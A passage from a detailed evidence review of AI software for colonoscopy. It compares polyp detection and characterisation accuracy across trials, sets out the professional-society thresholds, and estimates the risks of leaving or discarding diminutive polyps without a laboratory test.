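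To find out why, the researchers surveyed the Stanford endoscopists before and after telling them the result, and interviewed 11 of them. After using the software, 81% trusted it to detect polyps visible on the screen and 72% wanted it for all their colonoscopies, so distrust did not explain the result. Before hearing the result, 43% believed the software had improved their performance. These answers are a reason not to rely on an endoscopist's impression that the software helps.

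The endoscopists offered several explanations:

- **Few extra finds.** 62% agreed that the software may not have found many polyps that they would have missed.
- **Ignored alerts.** A third agreed that the green box might have appeared so often that endoscopists ignored it. Twelve had turned off the sound.
- **Less careful exposure.** 29% agreed that endoscopists might have relaxed their efforts to expose the bowel lining. Those with the highest ADRs were more likely to think so.

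None of these explanations had enough support to settle the matter, and people may not know why they missed something. Watkins and colleagues suspect that endoscopists miss more polyps by failing to expose the bowel lining than by overlooking what is on the screen. The software can help only with the second kind of miss. *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy* supports their suspicion. It pools trials of a soft cuff that fits on the endoscope and holds back the folds of the bowel. Adding the cuff to detection software raised ADR by a factor of 1.13 compared with the software alone, so better exposure reveals adenomas that the software alone misses.

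It is unclear why randomised trials find a gain and Stanford didn't. Endoscopists may work harder when researchers are watching, but this alone should improve both groups in a trial, so something must affect the software group more. Some of the Stanford endoscopists described a friendly competition to spot polyps before the software did, and 48% said it made them concentrate on exposing the lining. Both effects could be stronger in a trial, where everyone knows that detection is being measured. Endoscopists who hope the software will succeed could also search less carefully without it. Financial interests are probably not the main cause, since Shinozaki and colleagues found similar gains after excluding trials with ties to manufacturers.

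Researchers could test the exposure explanation by measuring how much of the lining appears on the video in each group. If endoscopists expose more of it when the software is on, some of the gain comes from endoscopists examining more carefully. Patients would still benefit, but hospitals could not count on the effect lasting once the software became routine.

### More harmless polyps removed

Endoscopists who find more polyps also remove more harmless ones. In EAGLE, they removed 700 pieces of tissue with the software and 517 without. Kader and colleagues counted adenomas, SSLs and certain large hyperplastic polyps as worth removing, and these made up about 54% of removals in both groups. They conclude that the software did not increase unnecessary removals, but this is true only of the proportion. The number of removals that did not meet their definition rose from 241 to 323, or from about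 57 to 77 per 100 colonoscopies.

The increase was smaller in the other trials. In Italy, removals of harmless growths and normal tissue rose from 203 to 263, or about 12 more per 100 colonoscopies. In Taiwan, the averages imply about 6 more non-adenoma polyps per 100 colonoscopies, some of which may have been SSLs. The difference between trials probably reflects both how readily endoscopists remove what the software marks and how often it marks harmless tissue.

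These removals mainly take extra time and laboratory work. Downes and colleagues found that the software lengthened procedures by no more than about one to two minutes. Finding more adenomas can also bring forward a patient's next colonoscopy. In the Taiwanese trial, 10.4% of the software group would have been due back after three to five years under American guidelines, compared with 7.2% of the comparison group. The additional work and earlier colonoscopies are worthwhile if the extra adenomas would have become dangerous, which depends on the link between ADR and cancer.

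### Does a higher ADR mean fewer cancers?

Researchers use ADR as a stand-in for cancer prevention because endoscopists with higher ADRs have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Hsu and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional percentage point of ADR is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between colonoscopies. If the same relationship held for increases in ADR due to software, EAGLE's gain of 7.3 points would prevent about a fifth of these cancers.

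But the estimate comes from observational studies of endoscopists who worked without detection software. An endoscopist with a high ADR probably also cleans and exposes the bowel better, recognises subtle SSLs and removes growths more completely. All these skills could prevent cancer, and ADR is partly a marker for them. Software can raise ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas without improving these other skills, so the same increase may prevent fewer cancers than estimated.

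The benefit may also shrink as detection improves. Kader and colleagues cite New Hampshire registry data on how many adenomas endoscopists find per colonoscopy. Compared with patients of a lower-detecting group, patients of endoscopists who found 0.50 to 0.70 had 0.22 times the risk of later cancer, and patients of those who found more than 0.70 had 0.19 times the risk. EAGLE's increase from 0.62 to 0.82 is a move from the first range to the second, and the registry shows only a small difference in risk between them.

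Finding small adenomas still has some benefit because some of them grow into advanced ones, but the benefit is likely to be small and slow to appear. A simulation led by researchers at the University of Oslo estimated that software would increase polyp detection by about 8% but have minimal effect on cancer risk, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk*. The simulation depends on assumptions about how many small polyps become cancer, so it cannot replace a measurement of the effect. But it is better evidence than multiplying the gain in ADR by 3%, because it can treat small and large polyps differently. There would be a stronger case that software prevents cancer if it reliably found more large polyps and SSLs, as CADDIE did in EAGLE.

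No trial has yet measured whether AI reduces later bowel cancer or death. Downes and colleagues, who searched for studies up to June 2025, found no data on these outcomes for any product, and the 2026 trials described here do not provide any. Suppose that 0.5% of patients developed bowel cancer in the ten years after an ordinary colonoscopy, an invented figure, and that the software prevented a fifth of those cancers. A trial would need about 70,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The software it tested would be at least ten years old by the time it finished.

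## Can the software judge a polyp as accurately as a doctor?

In the most favourable studies, characterisation software alone was about as accurate as experienced endoscopists at telling adenomas from other polyps, but in several recent studies from ordinary practice it was much less accurate. Endoscopists who see the software's labels do about as well as those who don't, so there is little evidence yet that it improves their diagnoses.

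A study can use histology to check the software's label, the endoscopist's own diagnosis, or the diagnosis an endoscopist makes after seeing the label. Summaries often fail to distinguish these results. A hospital that wants better diagnoses needs to compare endoscopists with and without the software, because a product can be very accurate alone and still not improve its endoscopists' diagnoses. The accuracy of the software alone matters most if endoscopists will follow its labels without judging the polyp themselves.

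### How accurate is accurate enough?

Professional societies have set thresholds for relying on optical diagnosis. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy accepts leaving diminutive rectosigmoid polyps in place if the negative predictive value is at least 90%. For removed polyps to be discarded without testing, the date set for the next colonoscopy must, in at least 90% of patients, match the date histology would have given. Both thresholds apply only to diagnoses made with high confidence.

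The European society, ESGE, uses sensitivity and specificity instead. *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* (Houwen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) sets the standard at 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for leaving polyps in place, and at 80% for both for discarding them after removal. These standards also cover only high-confidence diagnoses, and they apply to both software and endoscopists. Sensitivity can be lower for discarding because the endoscopist removes the adenoma anyway.

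The European panel based its vote partly on a simulation that applied fixed levels of accuracy to the records of real screening patients. Among 1,000 people with at least one diminutive polyp at screening colonoscopy, an endoscopist who recognised 90% of diminutive adenomas and 80% of hyperplastic polyps would leave 26 adenomas or other precancerous growths in the rectosigmoid and avoid removing 324 harmless polyps. An endoscopist who recognised only 80% of the adenomas would leave 44 precancerous growths. In people who had a colonoscopy because of a positive stool test, the numbers of precancerous growths left would be 37 and 72, because more of their polyps are adenomas.

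An endoscopist can meet one society's threshold and miss the other's. In the simulation, an endoscopist who correctly identifies 80% of adenomas and 80% of hyperplastic polyps meets the European standard for discarding polyps. But under American follow-up guidelines, only 80% of patients screened by colonoscopy would get the right date for their next examination, short of the 90% the American society requires. Under European follow-up guidelines, 95% would.

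### The software on its own

The early results for GI Genius were very good. *Artificial Intelligence Allows Leaving-In-Situ Colorectal Polyps* (Hassan, Balsamo and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on 295 diminutive rectosigmoid polyps. The software labelled 291 of them, with a negative predictive value of 97.6%. Endoscopists could have left 82% of the polyps in place.

An Italian team then ran GI Genius and Fujifilm's CAD EYE side by side on two monitors while one endoscopist examined each polyp. MDedge's *Two AI optical diagnosis systems appear clinically comparable for small colorectal polyps* reports a sensitivity of 86.4% and a specificity of 92.4% for GI Genius, against 81.8% and 94.9% for CAD EYE. Both had an NPV of at least 97%, which met the American threshold for leaving polyps in place, but neither reached the 90% sensitivity that the European threshold requires. Several of the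 researchers had consulted for companies in the field, including both manufacturers.

*Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ* (Hassan, Misawa and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine studies of software alone, covering 3,237 small rectosigmoid polyps. Sensitivity was 87.3% and specificity 88.9%, so the average product came close to the European standard. The confidence interval for sensitivity (79.2% to 92.5%) is too wide to show whether it met that standard.

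The Danish study of June 2026 is much less favourable. Lagström and colleagues recorded the labels that GI Genius gave in white light at four centres, during colonoscopies by endoscopists with varying experience. They did not record the endoscopists' own diagnoses, so the study measures the software alone. Of 221 diminutive rectosigmoid polyps, 33 received no prediction, the software did not detect one, and three had missing data. The other 184 give this table:

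| | Histology: adenoma | Histology: not an adenoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software label: adenoma | 107 | 46 | 153 |
| Software label: non-adenoma | 8 | 23 | 31 |
| Total | 115 | 69 | 184 |

Sensitivity was 93%, which is high enough for the European standard. But specificity was 33%, far below the 80% that standard requires, and the NPV was 74%, well below the American threshold of 90%. The groups are small, so the confidence interval for the NPV is wide, from 55% to 88%, but even its upper end is below 90%. The software classified 71% of the polyps correctly, while calling every polyp an adenoma would have been correct for 62.5% of them.

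If the endoscopists had followed the labels, they would have left 31 polyps in place, 8 of which were adenomas. They would also have removed 46 polyps that were not adenomas. Specificity falls further, to 24%, if every polyp without a label counts as an adenoma, which is reasonable because an endoscopist relying on the software would have to remove it. The software didn't meet the European standard for discarding polyps either. Its specificity on diminutive polyps across the whole colon was 36%.

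Other studies have found similarly low specificity. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* (Rondonotti, Bergna and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 38.1% for GI Genius at a hospital in Como, Italy. The review *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* gives a specificity of 37.8% for a system called POLAR. Davila-Piñón and colleagues report a specificity of 32.2% for the Spanish system PolyDeep.

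The choice of polyps may explain much of the gap between these studies and the early ones. In Como, the endoscopists left tiny rectal polyps in place without consulting the software if they looked obviously hyperplastic. Adenomas made up 70% of the remaining polyps in the lower part of the colon, compared with 13.5% of the rectosigmoid polyps in the two-monitor study. Obvious hyperplastic polyps are probably easy for the software too. Excluding them leaves the harmless polyps that look most like adenomas, which lowers specificity even though the software is the same.

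Something similar may have happened in Denmark, where the study included only polyps that the endoscopist removed. Lagström and colleagues also mention publication bias, which would make the earlier literature look too favourable. Rondonotti and colleagues defend their selection by arguing that endoscopists most need advice on doubtful polyps. This seems right. If endoscopists already recognise the easy polyps, a high score on a set full of them does little to show how much the software can help.

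### One device, two clinics

The mix of polyps also affects the NPV, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The two-monitor study and the Danish study are easy to compare because both tested GI Genius on diminutive rectosigmoid polyps. Among the polyps that the software labelled, 13.8% were adenomas in the two-monitor study and 62.5% in the Danish one. The table shows how each study's NPV would change if it had the other's proportion of adenomas.

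| Sensitivity and specificity | Share of adenomas | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Two-monitor study: 86.4% and 92.4% | 13.8% (its own) | 98% |
| Two-monitor study: 86.4% and 92.4% | 62.5% (Danish) | 80% |
| Danish study: 93.0% and 33.3% | 62.5% (its own) | 74% |
| Danish study: 93.0% and 33.3% | 13.8% (two-monitor) | 97% |

In the last row, 138 of every 1,000 polyps are adenomas and 862 are not. With a sensitivity of 93%, the software labels about 10 of the adenomas "non-adenoma". With a specificity of 33.3%, it gives the same label to 287 of the other polyps. So 287 of its 297 "non-adenoma" labels, or 97%, are correct.

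So swapping the two studies' shares of adenomas nearly swaps their NPVs. With either study's accuracy figures, the software passes the American threshold of 90% in the clinic with few adenomas and fails it in the clinic with many. In the two-monitor study, an endoscopist who declared every polyp harmless without looking would have been right 86% of the time, close to the threshold.

A high NPV doesn't show that the software is useful, either. With the Danish accuracy figures, endoscopists in the low-adenoma clinic could leave only 297 of every 1,000 polyps in place, compared with about 815 with the figures from the two-monitor study. The NPVs are almost the same, but the device in the two-monitor study would avoid far more unnecessary removals.

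The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that a low share of precancerous polyps may have inflated one study's NPV of 96.1%. It also describes a system that passed the threshold even though 188 of the 284 diminutive polyps were neoplastic. The system's NPV was 91.5%, because its sensitivity was 96.3% and its specificity 78.1%. So software can pass in a clinic with many adenomas, but it has to be considerably more accurate than GI Genius was in Denmark.

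A hospital that wants to use the American threshold therefore needs to know what share of its own diminutive rectosigmoid polyps are adenomas. The European standard avoids part of the problem because, by definition, sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that share. But the Como results suggest that they can still change when endoscopists set aside the easy polyps first.

### Doctors with and without the software

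*Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, the largest comparison in routine practice, comes from Montreal and covers 30 endoscopists, 17 of them trainees. They recorded a diagnosis for each diminutive polyp between January 2021 and July 2025. Endoscopists who used the software recognised 85.6% of adenomas, compared with 83.8% for those who did not. The software's own labels were correct for 76.1% of adenomas.

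The difference between endoscopists with and without the software could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the true effect between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 6. Specificity was also similar, and endoscopists made a similar share of diagnoses with high confidence (84.9% with the software and 81.1% without).

Endoscopists used the software if it was available in the room and they wanted it, and were not randomly assigned to use it. Those who used it may therefore have differed from those who did not, or may have used it on different patients. Either difference could hide a benefit or create the appearance of one. It is harder to explain the gap between 76.1% and 85.6% this way, because both figures come from procedures in which the software was running. The endoscopists must have recognised many adenomas that the software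 mislabelled.

Some studies record the same endoscopist's diagnosis before and after the software's label appears, so differences between patients can't distort the comparison. Hassan, Misawa and colleagues pooled four studies of this kind, covering 2,503 small rectosigmoid polyps. Endoscopists would have left 55.4% of the polyps in place before seeing the label and 58.4% after. They would have wrongly left 8.2% of the neoplastic polyps before and 7.5% after. Neither change was statistically significant. The decisions in all these studies were simulated, and endoscopists might judge differently if the polyp were really going to stay.

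*Artificial Intelligence for Real-Time Prediction of the Histology of Colorectal Polyps* (2024), a study sponsored by the endoscope maker Olympus, found that the software gave general endoscopists little help, although they might be expected to benefit more than endoscopists at specialist centres. It did not increase their sensitivity, and it raised their specificity only slightly, to a level the researchers still considered suboptimal. The endoscopists could have left 49.5% of 743 diminutive rectosigmoid polyps in place with the software and 47.9% without it.

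Endoscopists in the two-monitor study had almost no room to improve. Their high-confidence diagnoses had an NPV of 97.8% without the software and 97.7% with it. The researchers attributed this to the skill of endoscopists at an academic centre and warned that endoscopists at community hospitals might not match it.

In the Como study, specificity was 38.1% for the software alone and 58.9% for endoscopists who had seen its label. The endoscopists therefore improved on the software's labels, but the study does not show whether the labels improved their diagnoses. Rondonotti and colleagues could not record the diagnoses endoscopists would have made without the label, because it appears as soon as the software detects a polyp and the centre had no second screen. The endoscopists could also switch to blue light and knew where in the bowel the polyp was, so they might have done just as well with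 the software turned off.

### Which doctors make the comparison

Software looks best when it is compared with weak endoscopists. *Performance of a novel computer‐aided diagnosis system* (Hossain, Abdelrahim and colleagues, 2023) compared software from the Japanese company NEC with endoscopists on 115 still images of polyps. For diminutive polyps in white light, the software was right 84.8% of the time and the endoscopists 53.7%, with a sensitivity of only 48.1%. By contrast, endoscopists in Montreal, most of them trainees, recognised about 84% of adenomas unaided during real procedures. The still images may have been harder to judge than a live view from several angles, or the endoscopists may have been less skilled. In either case, the comparison is weak evidence about routine practice.

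This helps explain why reviews disagree. Curlej and Soldera (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in predicting colorectal polyp histology*, conclude that software meets the criteria for replacing histology. They put its overall accuracy at 93%, against 82% for human experts, but the studies they pooled varied widely in imaging methods and in the skill of the endoscopists. Antzoulas and colleagues reach a different conclusion, based on three earlier meta-analyses in which software did better than non-experts but not better than experts. They add that studies during live colonoscopy have not shown a significant improvement from using it.

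*Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* summarises two trials of CAD EYE during real procedures, and both support the more cautious reading. In one, the software was 71.6% accurate and the experts were 75.2% accurate. In the other, the software was 81% accurate and the experts 86%, and the software's sensitivity was significantly lower than the experts'.

Software that mainly helps less experienced endoscopists could still be valuable, because most patients are not examined by experts in optical diagnosis. The evidence that it helps them is mixed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted optical diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy in clinical practice* (2022) reports that experts using the CAD EYE software were 91.9% accurate and non-experts 82.3%, though the non-experts quickly approached the experts' level during the study. They might have improved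 through practice alone, since the study did not follow a similar group without the software.

In Como, experts using GI Genius had an NPV of 89.1%, and non-experts using it had 80.0%. With so few polyps, the difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the software made the two groups equal. Rondonotti and colleagues conclude that their results do not fully support the hope that AI will standardise diagnosis in small or inexperienced centres.

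### Polyps left out of the score

Most of these figures leave out polyps for which the software's or the endoscopist's diagnosis was uncertain. This is reasonable if those polyps go to the laboratory, as the societies intend. But the more polyps are left out, the fewer laboratory tests the tool can save, so a hospital needs to know how many polyps each study left out as well as how accurate the remaining diagnoses were.

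The share of polyps that the software labels varies considerably. GI Genius labelled 98.6% of the diminutive rectosigmoid polyps in its 2022 study, but only 81.4% of the diminutive polyps in Como. In the CAD EYE study, endoscopists using the software made 92.3% of their diagnoses with high confidence. An endoscopist's technique might affect how often the software can make a prediction. In the Danish data, the software gave no prediction for 10.6% of polyps when an experienced endoscopist held the camera and 14.0% when a less experienced one did, but this difference could be due to chance.

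Exclusions can also make a comparison unfair. The Como figures for software alone cover the 374 polyps with a label and a laboratory result, while the figures for endoscopists using the software cover the 376 that they diagnosed with high confidence. The two sets overlap heavily, but the endoscopists could set aside polyps that the software had labelled wrongly, which may explain some of their advantage. In the PolyDeep study, endoscopists diagnosed all 385 polyps and the software only 329, so the software's higher sensitivity (82.6%, against 76.6% for endoscopists) is partly a result of diagnosing fewer polyps. The software's figure is also for any neoplastic growth, while the endoscopists' is for adenomas.

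Researchers could make these comparisons fairer by reporting one result for the polyps that both the software and the endoscopist diagnosed, and another for all polyps, counting each doubtful one as sent to the laboratory. The second result would show how much work a hospital could save.

### Sessile serrated lesions

The Danish study counted sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) without dysplasia as non-adenomas, which makes a large difference to the results. Across the whole colon, GI Genius labelled 78 polyps "non-adenoma". The researchers scored 64 of these labels as correct and 14 as missed adenomas, but 34 of the 64 were SSLs without dysplasia. If these SSLs are counted as lesions that need removal, only 30 of the 78 labels (38%) marked a polyp that was safe to leave.

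That figure should not be applied to other hospitals, because SSLs were much more common in the Danish study than in Montreal. Many SSLs also lie higher in the colon, where the leave-in-place strategy does not apply.

Other products also perform poorly on sessile serrated lesions. POLAR recognised 17.1% of them, and CAD EYE misclassified 22 of 23 in one of its trials, according to *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*.

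Endoscopists do not reliably recognise SSLs either. In a Montreal analysis that included 140 SSLs, Oleksiw and colleagues found that endoscopists recognised 55.7% of them with the software and 38.6% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and software with no category for SSLs is unlikely to have caused all of it. The endoscopists who chose to use the software may have been better at recognising these lesions.

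### When histology is wrong

All these scores are calculated as if the pathologist's diagnosis were always correct. Houwen and colleagues suggest assuming that about 10% of routine laboratory diagnoses of polyp type are wrong, unless several specialist pathologists review each polyp and examine all the tissue. That error rate limits how well even perfect software can score.

Suppose the software correctly labels 100 polyps, of which 60 are adenomas and 40 are harmless. A pathologist who gets 10% of each type wrong will report 6 adenomas as harmless and 4 harmless polyps as adenomas. The pathologist therefore reports 58 adenomas, of which the software labelled 54 "adenoma", so its measured sensitivity is 93%. The pathologist reports 42 harmless polyps, of which the software labelled 36 "harmless", so its measured specificity is 86%. Its measured NPV is 36 out of 40, or 90%, which only just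 meets the American threshold even though the software made no mistakes.

According to *Using Computer-aided Optical Diagnosis and Expert Review to Evaluate Colorectal Polyps* (2024), laboratories report about 10% of polyps as normal lining or a fold of it. If such a polyp was really an adenoma, the software's correct "adenoma" label counts as a false alarm.

This cannot explain most of the false alarms in Denmark. Of the 34 polyps that came back as normal tissue, the software had labelled at most 29. Even if all 29 were really adenomas and the software had labelled every one "adenoma", removing them from the false alarms would raise the specificity across all polyps from 36% to 43%, still far below 80%. Pathologists may have made other mistakes, but they would have had to make a great many to close the rest of the gap.

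If a laboratory mistakes an SSL for a hyperplastic polyp, the mistake doesn't affect the score of software that puts both types in the same class, because "non-adenoma" counts as correct either way. But the patient may still be left with a precancerous growth. When specialists re-examine polyps that a laboratory has called hyperplastic, they reclassify about 11% as SSLs, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

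Imperfect histology is also an argument for optical diagnosis, since the realistic alternative is a laboratory that sometimes makes mistakes and never receives some of the polyps. Houwen and colleagues note that lost polyps are usually assumed to be adenomas, which is often wrong. They cite a reanalysis of an earlier British study suggesting that endoscopists and laboratories may be about equally accurate per polyp found when lost polyps are counted. That comparison involved endoscopists trained in optical diagnosis, so it does not show that the current software would do as well.

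## Is it safe to leave or discard a polyp without a laboratory test?

Leaving one tiny rectosigmoid polyp in place, or discarding it untested, probably exposes the patient to very little risk, because so few of these polyps ever become cancer. There is little direct evidence, though. The first randomised trial of leaving polyps in place with software support measured what endoscopists found during the colonoscopy, not what happened to patients later. Any estimate of long-term harm therefore has to combine the error rate of the labels with what researchers know about tiny polyps.

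### The PRACTICE trial

In the PRACTICE trial, researchers at four Italian centres randomly assigned 895 patients to two groups between October 2022 and April 2024. In one group, the endoscopist could leave a diminutive rectosigmoid polyp in place after judging it harmless from its appearance and the software's label, while in the other, the endoscopist removed every polyp. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% when endoscopists could leave these polyps and 46.5% when they removed every polyp, a difference of −1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 4.9).

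PRACTICE was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new strategy is worse than the usual one by more than a tolerable amount. The researchers set this margin in advance at 10 points, and the new strategy would pass only if the whole confidence interval stayed within it. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss. The lower end of the interval was −8.9, just inside the margin. The margin was also generous. In the EAGLE trial, detection software raised ADR by about 7 points, so a hospital could lose more than that entire gain with a strategy that still counts as non-inferior.

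ADR also measures the share of patients with at least one adenoma detected, so it is unaffected by an adenoma left in a patient who has another one removed. No pathologist examined the polyps left in the bowel, so there is no direct count of the adenomas among them.

The number of adenomas found per patient is more informative. *Artificial Intelligence for Leaving in Situ Colorectal Polyps* (Antonelli, Desideri and colleagues, 2025) reports it for the 847 patients whose bowels were clean enough. Endoscopists removed 1.48 polyps per patient when they could leave some in place and 2.98 when they could not, but they found similar numbers of adenomas (1.01 and 0.96 per patient). So they left roughly 1.5 polyps per patient with no apparent drop in the number of adenomas found. The results don't rule out a drop of up to 14%, however. If both groups had the same number of polyps to begin with, a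 14% drop would mean that about 9% of the polyps left behind were adenomas, a negative predictive value (NPV) of about 91%.

Total removals fell by half, and removals of growths other than adenomas or cancers fell by more than three quarters, from 870 to 193, although some of these growths may have been sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) that were worth removing. Antonelli and colleagues describe the result as halving unnecessary removals, which understates the reduction. They recorded no bleeding or perforation in either group, so the patients who kept their polyps avoided no measurable bodily harm.

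Both groups used the software, so PRACTICE tested the strategy rather than the software. The endoscopists were experienced and might have left the same polyps without any label. In the earlier studies that recorded diagnoses before and after the label appeared, the label barely changed which polyps endoscopists would have left. The mix of polyps also favoured the strategy, since only 32% of the polyps removed were adenomas or cancers when the Italian endoscopists removed everything. In the Danish study, adenomas made up more than 60% of the labelled rectosigmoid polyps, so the same strategy would probably leave more adenomas behind.

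### Letting the software make the diagnosis

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024) describes a Montreal trial that randomly assigned 467 patients to one of two methods of diagnosing diminutive polyps. In the autonomous group, the software's label was the diagnosis, without any judgement by the endoscopist. In the assisted group, the endoscopist saw the label and then made the diagnosis.

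The software alone classified 77.2% of polyps correctly and the assisted endoscopists 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger for the date of the next colonoscopy, which matters most under resect-and-discard. The date matched the one histology would have given in 91.5% of the autonomous group and 82.1% of the assisted group. Dates can match more often than labels because one wrong label may not change the date, for example if the patient also has a larger adenoma that determines it.

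MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* reports that the researchers took this as a sign that human intervention could make outcomes worse, and that Fujifilm funded the trial but had no role in its design or analysis. Douglas Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, gives the software less credit. The endoscopists sometimes diagnosed an SSL, which brings the next colonoscopy forward, but the software had no SSL category. Rex argues that nobody can yet reliably tell a diminutive SSL from a hyperplastic polyp by eye, so endoscopists who tried were often wrong, and the software avoided the mistake.

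The direction of the errors supports Rex. The next colonoscopy would have come too early for 16.2% of the assisted group and 7.1% of the autonomous group. Subtracting these from the total errors leaves about 1.7% and 1.4% of patients whose next colonoscopy would have come too late. Coming too late is the more dangerous mistake, and the two methods made it about equally often.

Neither autonomous AI nor AI-assisted endoscopists looked accurate enough for leaving polyps in place. Healio's *Autonomous AI bests AI-assisted endoscopists in optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024) gives a negative predictive value (NPV) of 63% for the software and 71% for the assisted endoscopists. But these figures are not limited to the rectosigmoid, where harmless polyps are more common. A later analysis of the same trial, *Computer-assisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps up to 10 mm* (2025), found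 that the NPV for rectosigmoid adenomas was above 90%, even with polyps of up to 10 mm included.

The same analysis, which covers 463 polyps in 313 patients, tested how large a polyp endoscopists could discard. When optical diagnosis replaced the laboratory test only for polyps of up to 3 mm, the follow-up date matched the one based on histology in 94.6% of patients. Agreement fell to 89.5% with a limit of 5 mm and 85.9% with a limit of 10 mm, so only the 3 mm limit met the American threshold of 90%. Agreement was higher with a lower limit partly because more polyps went to the laboratory, leaving fewer optical diagnoses that could differ from histology. But advanced and serrated growths were also more common above 3 mm. A 3 mm limit would be hard to apply, since endoscopists usually estimate size by eye and, as Gibiino and colleagues note, often disagree.

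### How dangerous is a diminutive polyp?

Cancer in a diminutive polyp is very rare. Ponugoti, Cummings and Rex (2017), in *Risk of cancer in small and diminutive colorectal polyps*, examined records from 32,790 colonoscopies at Indiana University and found no cancers among 36,107 diminutive polyps. The true rate could still be up to about 1 in 12,000, given the sample size. The earlier studies they pooled had found 6 cancers in 30,388 polyps, or about 1 in 5,000.

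Signs of future danger are more common. In the Indiana data, 2.1% of diminutive adenomas were advanced, compared with 3.4% in the earlier studies. Ponugoti and colleagues warn that even expert pathologists often disagree about severe dysplasia and villous growth in small polyps. A small percentage can still matter. *The absolute number of small and diminutive adenomas with high-grade dysplasia* reports that most severely dysplastic growths are small or diminutive because there are so many small polyps.

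What happens to an adenoma left in the bowel is less clear, because doctors nearly always remove the ones they see. The most reassuring evidence comes from 361 people whose diminutive adenomas were deliberately left in place. Within five years, 1.4% of them had an advanced growth, compared with 0.8% of 1,017 people who had no adenomas at the start. The difference could be due to chance, and none of the advanced growths developed from an adenoma left in place. In other follow-up studies, mostly lasting two to three years, 6% of 1,034 untreated adenomas became advanced, but these adenomas included some of up to 9 mm.

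Five years is short compared with the 10 to 20 years a polyp usually takes to become cancer. AGA's *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes Dutch screening data suggesting that even cancers found more than four years after a colonoscopy may come from polyps the endoscopist missed. Polyps left in place on purpose could lead to cancer just as late.

### What happens if doctors leave 1,000 polyps?

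Suppose endoscopists leave 1,000 diminutive rectosigmoid polyps in place after diagnosing them as harmless. If the NPV is 90%, the lowest the American threshold allows, 100 of those polyps are adenomas. The cancer risk of leaving them depends on how many would become cancerous.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Model finds polyp surveillance effective for cancer prevention* describes a 2008 model of polyps found on CT scans. In the model, an unremoved diminutive polyp had a 0.08% risk of cancer over ten years, which gives 0.08 cancers per 100 adenomas. The model also produced the estimate that doctors must remove more than 2,000 diminutive polyps to prevent one cancer. The 0.08% risk implies about 1,250 removals, so it is the more cautious figure to use here.

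This may be too low, because only 0.6% of diminutive growths were advanced in the model. The model also had 15.7% of large polyps becoming cancer and treated a small advanced adenoma as equally dangerous. If 2.1% of the 100 adenomas are advanced, as in Indiana, and 15.7% of those become cancer, there would be about 0.3 cancers. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the NPV of 74% that Lagström and colleagues measured in Denmark, which would mean leaving 260 adenomas.

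| Assumed risk | Cancers in ten years, NPV 90% | Cancers in ten years, NPV 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% of adenomas become cancer | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 2.1% are advanced, and 15.7% of those become cancer | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3.4% are advanced, and 15.7% of those become cancer | 0.5 | 1.4 |

At an NPV of 90%, there would be one cancer for every 2,000 to 12,500 polyps left in place. The higher estimates probably overstate the risk. The model's developers thought their assumption about small advanced adenomas exaggerated the danger, and many patients will have another colonoscopy within ten years, when an endoscopist can remove a polyp that has grown. But the calculation also treats the other 900 polyps as harmless, which is wrong if some are SSLs.

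Removing the 1,000 polyps also carries some risk. In the Beijing series of polyps measuring 4 to 9 mm, 0.23% of patients bled later and none had a perforation. If each of the 1,000 polyps belonged to a different patient, removing them would cause about two late bleeds, and probably fewer if the polyps were at the smaller end of that range. Since a cancer is much worse than a bleed that doctors can usually treat, the physical risks of removal don't give patients a strong reason to prefer leaving the polyps.

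The model's developers drew a stronger conclusion, arguing that removing diminutive polyps would cause more perforations than it would prevent cancers, and would cost $464,407 for each year of life gained. But their patients had only had a scan, so removing a polyp meant an additional colonoscopy. A patient who is already having a colonoscopy faces only the much smaller extra risk and cost of removing the polyp with a snare.

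The money saved is easier to estimate. London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *National focus on optical diagnosis* puts the potential saving from discarding polyps in England at up to £5 million a year, based on an estimated 130,000 fewer samples sent to the laboratory. That is about £38 per polyp, or £38,000 for the 1,000 polyps here. Leaving the polyps in place would also save the time and equipment needed to remove them. But an endoscopist who removes and discards them still saves the laboratory fee, which is much of the total saving, and still prevents the cancers in the table.

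The danger in discarding a polyp is that it may already contain an unnoticed cancer. If 130,000 polyps were discarded each year, about 26 would contain cancer at the rate found in the older studies. The Indiana data suggest between zero and 11. Endoscopists would presumably send the most suspicious polyps to the laboratory, which should reduce the number further, and removal alone may cure some of the remaining cancers.

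The patient also loses the detail in the pathologist's report, but this may matter little for follow-up. MDedge's *Metachronous advanced neoplasia linked to diminutive polyp number, not histology* describes an analysis of 12 American and European patient groups, which linked later advanced growths to the number of diminutive polyps and not to their histology. If that is right, the endoscopist mainly needs to count the adenomas correctly.

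### Why few clinics have adopted either strategy

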